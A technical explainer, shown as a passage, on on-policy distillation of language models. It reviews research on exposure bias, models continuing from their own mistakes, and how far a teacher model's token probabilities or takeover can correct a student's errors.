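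Foster and colleagues also construct cases in which practising on one's own output helps a lot. In one, the expert's first move is very complicated and its second is simple. A learner that only copies has to master the first move, but one that practises can get it wrong and learn to correct the mistake with the second. In another, the expert tells the learner how good each possible action is instead of just naming its own choice. This extra information can help enormously, but only if the learner practises on its own output. The token log-ratio resembles the expert naming its choice, except in the idealised case where the teacher's probabilities encode the chance of success.

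So the theory favours on-policy distillation when the student is too small to copy the teacher well and the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes. Only experiments can show whether real teachers recover.

### What the student learns to write after a mistake

When a car has left the track, a racing expert labelling the correct action will choose to steer back, because the expert is still trying to win the race. A language model, by contrast, assigns probabilities to the next token, and the most probable tokens after a flawed calculation may continue the calculation without correcting it.

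An early attempt to fix exposure bias avoided this difficulty but had another. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Samy Bengio and colleagues replaced some of the earlier words in a training text with words sampled from the model, and increased the share as training went on. The target at each position remained the next word of the original text. If the reference solution to the crate problem reads "Each crate holds 12 bottles. 4 × 12 = 48" and the model's "15" replaces the first "12", the target after "4 ×" is still "12", even though the solution now has 15 bottles in each crate.

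Ferenc Huszár objected in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) that scheduled sampling, which trains a model partly on its own words, teaches it to ignore what it has just written. Suppose that half of all training texts read "Paris France" and the other half "Rome Italy". If the model draws the first word itself but the target for the second still comes from the training text, "Paris" will be paired with "France" and "Italy" equally often. The loss is then lowest when the model gives each country a probability of 0.5, whatever the city. Even unlimited data wouldn't correct this, because the error is in the objective.

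On-policy distillation avoids the incoherent targets that scheduled sampling gives after an error, because the teacher computes its probabilities from the text the student wrote. After "4 × 15 =", for example, the teacher favours "60", so a student that matches it stays consistent with its own text. But that text includes the student's mistakes. Scheduled sampling at least takes its targets from a correct solution, whereas the teacher's targets lead back to one only if the teacher itself would correct the mistake when continuing from the student's text.

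### Early experiments on generated text

Researchers disagreed for some time about how much exposure bias matters in practice. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021), Tianxing He and colleagues gave language models prefixes from human text, from the models' own output and from deliberately corrupted text, and compared the continuations. Bad prefixes did only limited damage, and it didn't seem to build up, so the researchers concluded that the models could recover by themselves. But they studied open-ended text such as stories, where a model can recover from an odd sentence by becoming fluent again. That isn't enough in a calculation, because the final answer may still be wrong.

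Other studies found more harm. In translation, Chaojun Wang and Rico Sennrich reported in 2020 that exposure bias was partly responsible when a system produced fluent text unrelated to an unfamiliar source sentence. Training the system on its own translations, each scored as a whole, reduced the problem. Kushal Arora and colleagues applied Ross and Bagnell's theory to text generation in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) and found that errors did accumulate. The usual measure of a language model's quality did not reflect this accumulation because it scores the model only on human-written prefixes.

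*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, by Muru Zhang and colleagues (2023), comes closest to the argument about early mistakes. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a given number is prime. The models often began with a wrong yes or no and then invented facts to support it. When shown these false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%. The models could therefore have rejected many of the false claims, but their wrong opening answers made those claims likely.

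### Models that continue from their own mistakes

Mistakes can also make further, unrelated mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

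Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history, did worse when the history contained errors. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*. Asking the models to check their own answers didn't remove it completely.

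Qwen3 models with their thinking mode switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may have ignored the history, since their thinking text didn't refer to earlier answers and the software removed that text after each turn. Only the first would help a teacher in on-policy distillation, because the teacher can't score a line of a solution without taking the earlier lines into account.

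Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested how models continue after their own mistakes in mathematics problems, which are much harder than adding numbers to a total. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning solved problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Theron kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others, used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each flawed attempt, and had the model that made the mistake continue from just after it. For comparison, the models also continued from correct steps at similar points in their solutions. In another condition, a sentence after the wrong step began with "Wait" and said that the step seemed to contain an error.

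| Model | Correct answers after a correct step | After its own first mistake | After its own first mistake, plus a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 21.4% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 13.4% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 93.8% | 3.0% | 43.0% |

The first column somewhat overstates the models' success rates, because its prefixes come from attempts that ended correctly. The Phi-4 figures also rest on only 25 problems. Even so, a mistake lowered the chance of success by 63 to 91 percentage points. If a teacher did no better than these models when it took over, and a wrong token did as much damage as one of these wrong steps, the student in the 1,000-token example would lose between 0.32 and 0.45, much closer to the 0.5 for fatal mistakes than to the 0.025 for recoverable ones.

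The models' outputs contained almost no sign that a step was wrong. Their average stated confidence at the wrong step was between 95% and 99.9%, and it fell by ten points or more in at most 8.7% of cases. The models also rarely backtracked visibly. Qwen2.5-7B went back over its work in only 1.4% of continuations, although 21.4% ended correctly. It must often have corrected the mistake without comment, unless the marked step wasn't the actual error. On 100 test solutions with known errors, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the exact step in 85.

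The warning roughly doubled the success rate for most of the models, so part of the problem was failing to notice the mistake. But making a model doubt everything can hurt. When Theron set the stated confidence after a *correct* step to 10% and told the models to re-examine their work whenever confidence was low, Llama's success rate was 22.8 points lower than with a stated confidence of 95%.

Models may fail to notice a mistake partly because it appears in their own turn. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. It defines the "blind spot" as the percentage by which a model's correction rate falls when the error is its own. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. At that rate, a model that corrects 80% of a user's errors would correct only about 28% of identical errors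 in its own text. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Appending "Wait" to the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. Words such as "Wait" and "However", which often introduce a correction, are almost absent from the usual sets of example answers, while a typical text from a reasoning model contains dozens. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

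Tsui had inserted most of these errors, and models have more trouble detecting their own. When Tsui moved mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of these mistakes probably reflect gaps in the model's knowledge, which "Wait" can't fill. In self-distillation, or when the teacher is similar to the student, the teacher is likely to have the same gaps and may miss the same mistakes.

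Reasoning models do better with natural mistakes, but they still often fail to recover. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones on attempts in which a failure had occurred. On the MATH-500 test, the reasoning models still reached a correct answer in 40.8% of these attempts, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary models. On two tests that combine images with questions, the reasoning models had no advantage.

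Where the mistake occurs also matters. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's failed attempts at competition mathematics and found that errors often came early and then spread through steps that made sense locally, much as in the student's solution to the crate problem. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue 16 times from each. In the examples it shows, the success rate was high for the early cuts, then fell sharply rather than gradually. A single step may therefore turn a recoverable prefix into one that the model can rarely continue to a correct answer.

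### Mistakes inserted into a reasoning model's text

Natural mistakes occur mostly on problems that are hard for the model, which limits their value as evidence. Inserting a mistake into a correct solution avoids this limitation.

The largest such test has the most encouraging results. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 600 competition problems that all nine could solve. The researchers cut each model's correct reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and inserted one of several kinds of disturbance, such as a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. Each model then continued eight times. In most cases, the models solved nearly every problem in at least five of the eight continuations. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The two strongest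 stayed above 99% accuracy even after five separate wrong steps.

In a part of the experiment that resembles distillation more closely, one model began the reasoning, the researchers inserted the disturbance, and a different model finished. QwQ-32B passed the five-out-of-eight test on 97.1% of problems when it continued from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's text, and on 99.3% when it continued from its own. The small model passed on only 67.1%, even when it continued from QwQ-32B's text. Recovery therefore depended mainly on the model that continued, which is encouraging for distillation with a strong teacher and a weak student.

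However, these tests were easy in several ways. The models could already solve every problem, everything before the insertion was correct, and the wrong step came from another model rather than from their own misunderstanding. Some of the "wrong" steps may not have been wrong. In the paper's example, placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number makes it 12 less than nine times its original value. The supposedly faulty continuation expresses this relationship correctly and leads to the right answer, 64.

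The results are very different when the wrong text is longer and more plausible. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) inserted complete wrong solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model into the thinking of related models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These models' average accuracy was above 70% without the insertion but fell sharply with it. Telling them to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped much more, but accuracy still reached only about half its normal level at best.

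The two experiments are compatible. A good reasoning model can easily reject a single wrong step in an otherwise sound solution, but it has much more trouble rejecting a finished solution that includes a wrong answer and a justification for it. A student's attempt becomes more like that finished solution with every line the student writes after the mistake.

Expressing doubt isn't enough for a model to recover either. Yang and colleagues also inserted the opening of a solution to an unrelated question and read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed. In 29 of them, the model did start rechecking, but only details of the irrelevant solution, and it didn't detect that it was answering the wrong question.

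Disturbances near the start do the most damage, as von Recum and colleagues report for their insertions and *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) found with distracting text. DeepMath-1.5B recovered 71.5% of the time when the distraction came at the very beginning and at least 90% of the time when it came later. Training seems to matter as well as size, since DeepMath-1.5B also recovered more often on average than an 8-billion-parameter model (88.0% against 81.4%), although their ordinary test scores were almost equal.

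Models without this kind of reasoning training are less reliable. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), an arithmetic error in a partial solution reduced accuracy by 18% on average. A large model from Mistral lost much less, falling from 97% to 89%.

Models that act through software tools have more trouble recovering, because their mistakes change things outside the text. In *SecondChance* (2026), a model must fix an error made earlier in a task. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of cases on its own and 27% when given a repair plan. Some models corrected the original error quite often but almost never completed the recovery. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families when a tool malfunctioned. The reasoning models changed their plans more often but recovered no more often. They also noticed the fault less often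 in all three families, though the difference for DeepSeek's models could be due to chance. The results from mathematics are therefore probably too optimistic for a teacher that scores tool use.

### What a teacher would notice

Capable models notice some kinds of error more often than others in text they have to continue. A strong reasoning model almost always recovers from a single mistake it didn't make itself, in a problem it can solve. After natural mistakes on MATH-500, thinking models succeeded about 40% of the time. Models without reasoning training succeeded between 3% and 21% of the time after their own first mistakes, on problems they could sometimes solve. Outsiders have tested few of the strongest commercial models this way, because most providers don't let users insert text into a model's own turn. A laboratory that owns its teacher model could run the test itself.

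A distillation teacher faces much the same problem as the models in these experiments. The student's attempt usually appears where the teacher's own answer would be, which is also where Tsui's models missed most of the errors. The teacher's feedback signals an error only if the teacher gives a word such as "Wait" a higher probability than the student does.

Von Recum and colleagues found that about 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt. Doubt rose immediately after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. This reaction was more consistent in larger models. When the researchers instead had a model paraphrase the reasoning, which made it sound more assertive, doubt in the continuation fell to about 8%, and the share of correct answers also fell.

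Suppose the student has just made a mistake and begins its next sentence with "Wait" 15% of the time. The table shows the scores from three possible teachers, assuming "Wait" is the only way to express doubt. The push is calculated as in the earlier two-branch example.

| Teacher's probability of "Wait" | Score for "Wait" | Score for carrying on | Push on "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (it notices the mistake) | +0.69 | −0.19 | +0.113 |
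| 15% (it reacts as the student does) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% (the assertive text reduces its doubt) | −0.63 | +0.08 | −0.090 |

The 30% is an assumption, but it shows that a teacher that reacts more strongly than the student can give a useful correction even after missing the mistake itself. A teacher that only shares the student's habits produces the weak form of laundering. The last row shows the strong form, which requires the student to remain more doubtful than the teacher after the same text. If the assertive style also reduces the student's doubt, the score is close to zero again.

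The student gets the most help in the first few sentences after a mistake, while a strong teacher is still likely to favor a correction. If the student continues from the mistake, the prefix comes to resemble the complete wrong solutions that even 70-billion-parameter models failed to recover from. On-policy distillation should therefore work best with a reasoning teacher that is clearly stronger than the student, on problems the teacher can solve. A teacher of the student's size may lack the same knowledge as the student, and one without reasoning training may rarely correct an earlier mistake.

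## How often teacher and student agree on answers that turn out wrong

The token scores can correct a mistake only where the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's. *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) measures how often they differ in failed and successful attempts. For about two thirds of all tokens, the two models agreed and the attempt failed. That figure is so high mainly because the student failed so often, so it is weaker evidence that teachers overlook mistakes than it appears.

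### Sorting tokens by agreement and outcome

Ma used Qwen3-8B as the student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher, with thinking mode off. The student made four attempts at each problem in eight batches of 32 mathematics problems, or 1,024 attempts in all. The teacher scored every token, and an outcome check marked the final answers. Ma took all the measurements before any training update.

The token log-ratio $r$ can be positive or negative, so Ma converted it into a divergence that is never negative:

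$$d = e^{r} - 1 - r$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give a token the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. Its average over tokens the student samples is the reverse KL, because $e^r$ averages to one.

Ma counted a token as agreement if the divergence $d$ was at most 0.15, which allows the teacher's probability to be 0.55 to 1.65 times the student's. In the crate problem, if the student gave "15" a probability of 0.4, a teacher that gave it 0.6 would push the student further toward the mistake, while one that gave it 0.25 would mildly correct the mistake. Both would count as agreement, because $d$ is about 0.1 in each case.

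The table gives the share of all tokens in each of the four combinations. The second column repeats the measurement with an older pair, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The third covers only problems that Qwen3-32B solved in all four of its own attempts.

| | Qwen3 pair | Qwen2.5 pair | Qwen3 pair, problems the teacher solved 4 out of 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, correct answer | 24.58% | 26.71% | 79.43% |
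| Disagreement, correct answer | 1.61% | 1.19% | 4.66% |
| Agreement, wrong answer | 67.84% | 67.68% | 14.76% |
| Disagreement, wrong answer | 5.96% | 4.43% | 1.16% |
| *Share of attempts that were correct* | 36.23% | 32.13% | 86.91% |

The large share of agreement on failed attempts doesn't depend on the exact threshold below which a token counts as agreement. When Ma varied the threshold from 0.05 to 0.25 on three batches, the share stayed between 68.54% and 74.82%. A few very long failures didn't produce it, since at least 89% of the failed attempts in those runs had more than 80% of their tokens below the threshold. Unfinished answers can't explain it either, because only 1.76% of the attempts in the main experiment reached the length limit.

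### How much of the overlap is chance

Suppose that agreement had nothing to do with whether an attempt succeeded. The student failed 63.77% of the time, and its failed attempts averaged 1,269.7 tokens, 1.6 times the 793.2 of its correct ones. Failed attempts therefore contained 73.8% of all tokens:

$$\frac{0.6377 \times 1269.7}{0.6377 \times 1269.7 + 0.3623 \times 793.2} = 0.738$$

The models agreed on 92.4% of tokens overall. Multiplying the two shares gives 68.2%, slightly more than the 67.84% Ma observed. The same calculation works for the other two columns.

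| | Tokens in failed attempts | Tokens with agreement | Overlap expected by chance | Overlap observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 pair | 73.8% | 92.4% | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 pair | 72.1% | 94.4% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3 pair, teacher 4 out of 4 | 15.9% | 94.2% | 15.0% | 14.8% |

The headline figure therefore mostly reflects the student's failure rate, the length of its failed attempts and how often the models agree in general. Two other figures from Ma are more informative. Of the tokens on which the models agreed, 26.60% belonged to correct attempts, compared with 21.28% of those on which they disagreed. (Both figures are below the student's 36.23% accuracy because correct attempts are shorter and contribute fewer tokens.) This suggests that disagreement is a slightly bad sign, but the difference is uncertain because the 95% intervals that Ma obtained by resampling the eight batches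 overlap. Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *DiffGate*, found that average disagreement predicted correctness in mathematics no better than chance.

In the same data, the teacher and student agreed on 93.8% of the tokens in correct attempts and 91.9% in failed ones. On problems the teacher had solved in all four tries, they agreed on 92.7% of the tokens in failed attempts. So the drop from 67.84% to 14.76% came from fewer failures, and the teacher was no more likely to disagree when the student did fail.

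This evidence is consistent with the laundering argument, since a teacher that reacted strongly to flawed text would disagree with much more of it. But it doesn't establish it, partly because the main experiment used a weak teacher. Qwen3-32B solved only 38.15% of the problems per attempt, barely more than the student's 36.23%, so a laboratory would have little reason to distil from it on these problems. Restricting the test to problems the teacher had solved in all four attempts helps, but a problem it has an 80% chance of solving would still pass that filter 41% of the time.

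### What an agreed token in a failed attempt might be

A failed attempt contains many correct tokens. Everything before the first mistake may be correct, and much of what comes after may follow logically from that mistake, like the "60" in the crate problem.

*SCOPE* (2026) gives rough proportions for a different task, shopping on a simulated website. In annotated runs, 42.4% of the steps in failed attempts were correct, and 29.8% of the steps in successful attempts were wrong. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of math solutions with the first wrong step marked, some solutions with correct final answers also contain wrong steps, and their share is larger on the harder problem sets. The correctness of the final answer is therefore not a reliable label for a single token on which teacher and student agree.

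The laundering argument depends on what the teacher does at the mistake, and an average over a whole attempt doesn't show that. The models disagreed on 8.1% of the tokens in failed attempts, or about 100 tokens in an attempt of average length, but a mistake may be a single token. The four shares could have been the same whether the teacher flagged every mistake in Ma's data or none of them.

Ma's worked example leaves the same question open. In one failed attempt, the student answered 16 when the correct answer was 14. The teacher and student agreed on 93.7% of the attempt's 2,666 tokens and disagreed on about 170. Ma doesn't mark where the reasoning went wrong, so the mistake could be in the tokens they agreed on or in the ones they didn't.

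### Whether the disagreements contain the mistakes

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, tested how useful the disagreements are by acting on them. Their teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, was much more capable than their student, Qwen3-1.7B, solving 76.9% of the test problems compared with the student's 28.4%. The two models had different top choices for the next token at 13.93% of positions, and the 20% of positions with the highest reverse KL accounted for 94% of the loss.

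In a further experiment, a program replaced some of the student's tokens with the teacher's first choice as the student wrote, only at positions where their first choices differed. Replacing tokens at about 90% of these positions, roughly 408 per attempt, raised accuracy to 74.5%. This is unsurprising, because a student with nearly all of its differences removed is close to being the teacher. The results with few replacements are more informative. About 23 replacements at random disagreements raised accuracy to 36.1%, and a similar number chosen by the size of the disagreement gave accuracy 15 to 18 percentage points higher than that.

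For this pair, large disagreements often occurred where a correction would help, which is evidence against the premise that the teacher often misses the mistake. But the experiment let the student continue from the corrected text after each replacement, an advantage it doesn't have in distillation. Replacing one token in a failed attempt also had little effect, raising the success rate from 9.9% to 11.3% on ten problems that the teacher solved every time and the student never did.

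In *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what agreement between teacher and student can hide. Their student model acted in a simulated science laboratory and on a simulated shopping site. At selected points, they compared the student's own action with one from the teacher, and the student finished the task after each. They repeated each comparison five times and sorted the decisions by the average size of the token log-ratio.

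Among the 20% of decisions with the smallest gaps, the teacher's and student's actions led to different outcomes 7.6% of the time. Among the 20% with the largest gaps, the teacher's action turned failure into success in 8.8% of cases and success into failure in 10.8%. A large gap was a fairly good sign that a decision mattered, but a poor sign that the teacher's choice was better for that student. The student often couldn't complete the task after taking the teacher's action.

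The 7.6% can arise because two models that agree may give similar probabilities to several actions and then draw different ones. In the crate problem, one model may draw "12" and the other "15" even if their probabilities are identical.

*Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similarly weak connection between disagreement and the value of help. It compared a student's three-turn continuations with and without a one-sentence hint from the teacher. The hint brought no gain in 37% of 286 comparisons. The turn where a hint helped most was also the turn with the highest KL in only a third of the attempts.

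### Why agreement comes so easily

A model usually has little choice about its next token. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote in thinking mode. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which is about the level when a model is 99.9% sure of one token. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, close to that of a coin toss. The most predictable tokens mostly finished a word or a mathematical expression the model had already begun. A capable teacher will nearly always predict such tokens too.

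The two models may also have learned to agree during earlier training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba's engineers trained the smaller Qwen3 models, including the 8-billion-parameter one, by on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B or a larger model. The student in Ma's main experiment had therefore already learned to match its teacher or a related model. This is probably not the whole explanation, since the older Qwen2.5 pair agreed on slightly more tokens.

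Teacher and student are also more likely to agree because they share a prefix that already contains the student's choice of method, its intermediate results and any mistakes. Repetition loops, which *Mismatch Matters* (2026) also describes, are an extreme case.

In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish *benign agreement*, on sound reasoning, from *degenerate agreement*, on text that has already gone wrong. They argue that degenerate agreement shows up as a long stretch of low KL from which the teacher's signal doesn't fully recover. More than 60% of the attempts they examined contained such a stretch. This isn't an estimate of how often students go wrong unnoticed, because the researchers didn't sort the attempts by outcome and the figure depends heavily on their KL threshold. At the setting in their implementation, about 70%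 of recent attempts fall below the threshold in at least one 64-token window.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Shared Prefixes Hide*, show that the shared prefix can weaken a correction even when the teacher does object. The update for a token depends on the log-ratio and on how easily the student's probability can move. If the student gives the token a probability $q$ and the teacher gives it a lower probability $p$, the downward correction to the token's own *logit* (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is

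$$(1-q)\,\ln\frac{q}{p}$$

Suppose the teacher gives "15" a probability of only 0.1. The correction then depends on how sure the student was:

| Student's probability for "15" | Token log-ratio | Size of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.39 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | −2.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | −2.29 | 0.023 |
| 0.999 | −2.30 | 0.0023 |

As the student grows more confident in a mistake, the log-ratio becomes more negative, but the correction almost disappears. A student that gives its mistake 99% probability gets a correction about 36 times weaker than one that gives it 40%. The more confident student makes the mistake, and so receives the correction, more often, but at most 2.5 times as often. An early misreading can lead the student to give later wrong steps a probability near 1, so the teacher may have little effect even if it gives those steps a low probability.

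Lin and colleagues measured how common weak updates are, using the same two models as Li and colleagues. They counted tokens on which the models nearly agreed, along with tokens to which the student gave a probability of at least 95% and the teacher gave a lower probability. These made up 73% to 75% of all tokens but only about 0.5% of the total signal, measured at the logits.

They then had the student rescore its attempt with a random 20% of its earlier text hidden, while the teacher still read everything. The same tokens now supplied 16% to 23% of the signal, so many of them had been easy to predict only because of the earlier text. These tokens were not necessarily mistakes, because a student that correctly reuses a result from ten lines earlier also depends on the earlier text.

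This training method, which Lin and colleagues call *trajectory dropout*, raised the student's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.27 to 32.78. Three runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same result. The average did not improve when the student's own model was the teacher, so the method seems to need a teacher more capable than the student.

Trajectory dropout strengthens weak signals without improving the teacher's judgement. If it hides the first line of the failed crate solution, the student still has the original problem in its context and may favour "12" after "4 ×". The teacher's context includes "Each crate holds 15 bottles", so it favours "15". If the student gives "15" a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.95, the log-ratio is +2.94, and the update strongly reinforces the mistake. The benchmark gains suggest that helpful signals outweighed any such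 cases in these experiments, where the teacher could solve the training problems.

### Why agreement and a final verdict can't locate the mistake

An obvious remedy is to combine the token scores with the outcome check. Ma tried three simple versions, each for 150 training steps with two random seeds. The first trained on every attempt, regardless of outcome. The second trained only on correct attempts. The third did the same but added a contrast term, which raised the student's average log-probability for correct attempts relative to wrong attempts at the same problem.

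| Training | Final accuracy | Accuracy at the best checkpoint | Share of tokens with agreement on a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 76.17% | 78.91% | 28.29% |
| Correct attempts only | 75.20% | 76.76% | 27.48% |
| Correct attempts plus contrast | 76.95% | 78.22% | 33.36% |

None of these differences in accuracy means much. The test had 512 problems, so each run's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the order of the methods changes with the choice of checkpoint. Like the headline figure, the last column can rise because failed attempts get longer, even if the teacher's feedback on them doesn't change. Leaving out failed attempts didn't improve accuracy, which suggests they weren't doing serious harm, but it also removed any useful corrections in them.

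Ma explains the lack of improvement with a short argument. Let $z$ be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. A rule that uses only the local divergence and the final verdict gives each token a weight

$$w = f(d, z)$$

In the failed crate solution, "holds" comes before the mistake and "60" comes after it. The models agree on both tokens, so $d$ is close to zero for each, and $z$ is 0 for both because they belong to the same failed attempt. If the two tokens' divergences are equal, any $f$ gives them the same weight. The rule can keep, drop or penalise both, but it can't keep "holds" and drop "60".

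This is correct for a single attempt, but training uses many attempts, and averaging can separate tokens that the rule treats alike. Suppose the student writes "12" 60% of the time and always succeeds, and writes "15" 40% of the time and always fails. Reinforcement learning credits each attempt with its reward minus the average, which is +0.4 for a success and −0.6 for a failure. The words "Each crate holds" appear in every attempt, so their credits cancel out:

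$$0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$$

"15" always gets −0.6 and becomes less likely. After "15", every possible continuation also gets −0.6, so on average none gains or loses probability relative to the others. Training discourages only the mistake in the failed solution, although the rule never identified it.

Averaging works only if the student sometimes succeeds, and the noise cancels only over many attempts. Ma's argument is therefore best understood as a limit on what the student can learn from one attempt. It also doesn't cover rules that use more than a token's own divergence, such as Xin and colleagues' search for long stretches of low KL, though such stretches are common in correct attempts too.

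Training needs information about individual positions to locate a mistake within an attempt. Ma suggests using process labels for each step, comparing correct and wrong attempts at the same problem to find where they diverge, or running a test in which the teacher continues from the student's prefix. Ma didn't try any of these methods.

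## How far into a flawed answer the teacher can still help

Whether a teacher can still help after a student's mistake depends on three things: whether the teacher could finish the problem correctly from the student's text, whether its next-token probabilities favour a correction, and whether the student can carry that correction out. Distillation uses only those probabilities, so a teacher that could correctly finish the student's attempt may still teach the student very little.

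### When the teacher takes over

In a *handoff test*, the student writes the beginning of an attempt, the teacher writes the rest, and an outcome check marks the answer. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, ran this test on AIME problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the correct answer, a decline the paper calls *supervision fidelity decay*. *O²PD* (2026) reports the same decline on MATH-500 with a smaller student and teacher. It also reports that the student did better the more of the solution the teacher had written.

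Liu, Lou and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the teacher's accuracy after $t$ thousand tokens of student text:

$$\text{accuracy}(t) = b + \frac{A}{1 + e^{\varepsilon (t - t^*)}}$$

$t^*$ is the midpoint of the decline, $\varepsilon$ is its steepness, $b$ is the level at which accuracy settles, and $A$ is the total drop. They fitted it separately to the student's attempts before and after distillation. The table gives accuracies calculated from the two fits.

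| Tokens the student has written | Teacher's accuracy, original student | Teacher's accuracy, distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 67% | 66% |
| 7,000 | 59% | 50% |
| 14,000 | 48% | 31% |

The midpoint of the decline in the teacher's usefulness was at 7,430 tokens before distillation and 7,040 after it. The decline is gradual, although Liu, Lou and colleagues call the midpoint a boundary. On the first curve, the middle 80% of the decline takes about 20,000 tokens.

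The larger change is in the last row, where the teacher rescued far fewer of the distilled student's long prefixes. Liu, Lou and colleagues suspect that the student gets little useful feedback late in its attempts, so its late text drifts further from anything the teacher would write, which makes the feedback even worse. Alternatively, the distilled student may have finished easier problems sooner, leaving mostly hard problems among its longest prefixes.

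This test also can't separate the effect of a prefix's length from the effect of the errors in it. The student has had more chances to make a mistake in a longer prefix, and an attempt still unfinished after 14,000 tokens is probably on a hard problem.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) separates them by sorting attempts by how they ended. The student was Qwen3-1.7B after 80 steps of distillation, and the teacher was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The researchers took 150 correct and 150 wrong attempts at competition problems and cut each one at eight points, from the beginning to seven eighths of the way through. Each model then continued the attempt 16 times from every cut.

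| Attempts | Teacher's accuracy, first cut to last | Student's accuracy, first cut to last |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 93% or more at every cut | 81% → 94% |
| Wrong, on problems the teacher usually solves | 82% → 29% | 34% → 10% |
| Wrong, on problems the teacher usually fails | 14% → 5% | not given |

The teacher continued long correct prefixes almost perfectly, so length alone did little harm. When it continued the wrong attempts, its accuracy fell by more than half, even on problems it could usually solve. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports a marked decline on wrong attempts.

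The teacher's final answers suggest this happened because it often followed the student's mistake to the same conclusion. It gave the student's wrong answer only 1% of the time when it started from the beginning of a problem, but 35% of the time when it started from the last cut. Those matching answers made up half of its failures from that point.

About a third of the training signal came from prefixes from which the teacher itself would rarely have recovered. Wrong attempts supplied 61% of all tokens, and 53% of the tokens in those attempts followed a cut from which the teacher succeeded less than 20% of the time. Another 21% followed a cut from which it succeeded at least 80% of the time.

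Training can improve a teacher's ability to recover from a student's mistakes. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made a teacher better at solving problems from the beginning but helped it little with student prefixes. Rewarding it for reaching correct answers from student prefixes worked better, and it finished 2.55 percentage points more of them correctly than the ordinarily trained teacher. In *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), one round of similar teacher training improved the student's average score in all three pairs of models. A teacher's own test score therefore doesn't fully predict how well it will teach.

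### What the teacher's probabilities reveal

A teacher that follows a mistake may still be able to recognise it. In the experiment with the eight cuts, the researchers also asked the teacher to list the errors in each student prefix without seeing the correct answer. A second model, which had the answer, judged 73% to 81% of the listed errors to be real. The figure was 73% even for prefixes from which the teacher succeeded less than a fifth of the time. These percentages don't account for errors the teacher missed, and repeating an earlier error also counted as valid. Even so, the teacher could often name an error that it would have built on if it had continued the text. Ordinary distillation doesn't use this ability, because it uses only the teacher's probabilities for continuing the text.

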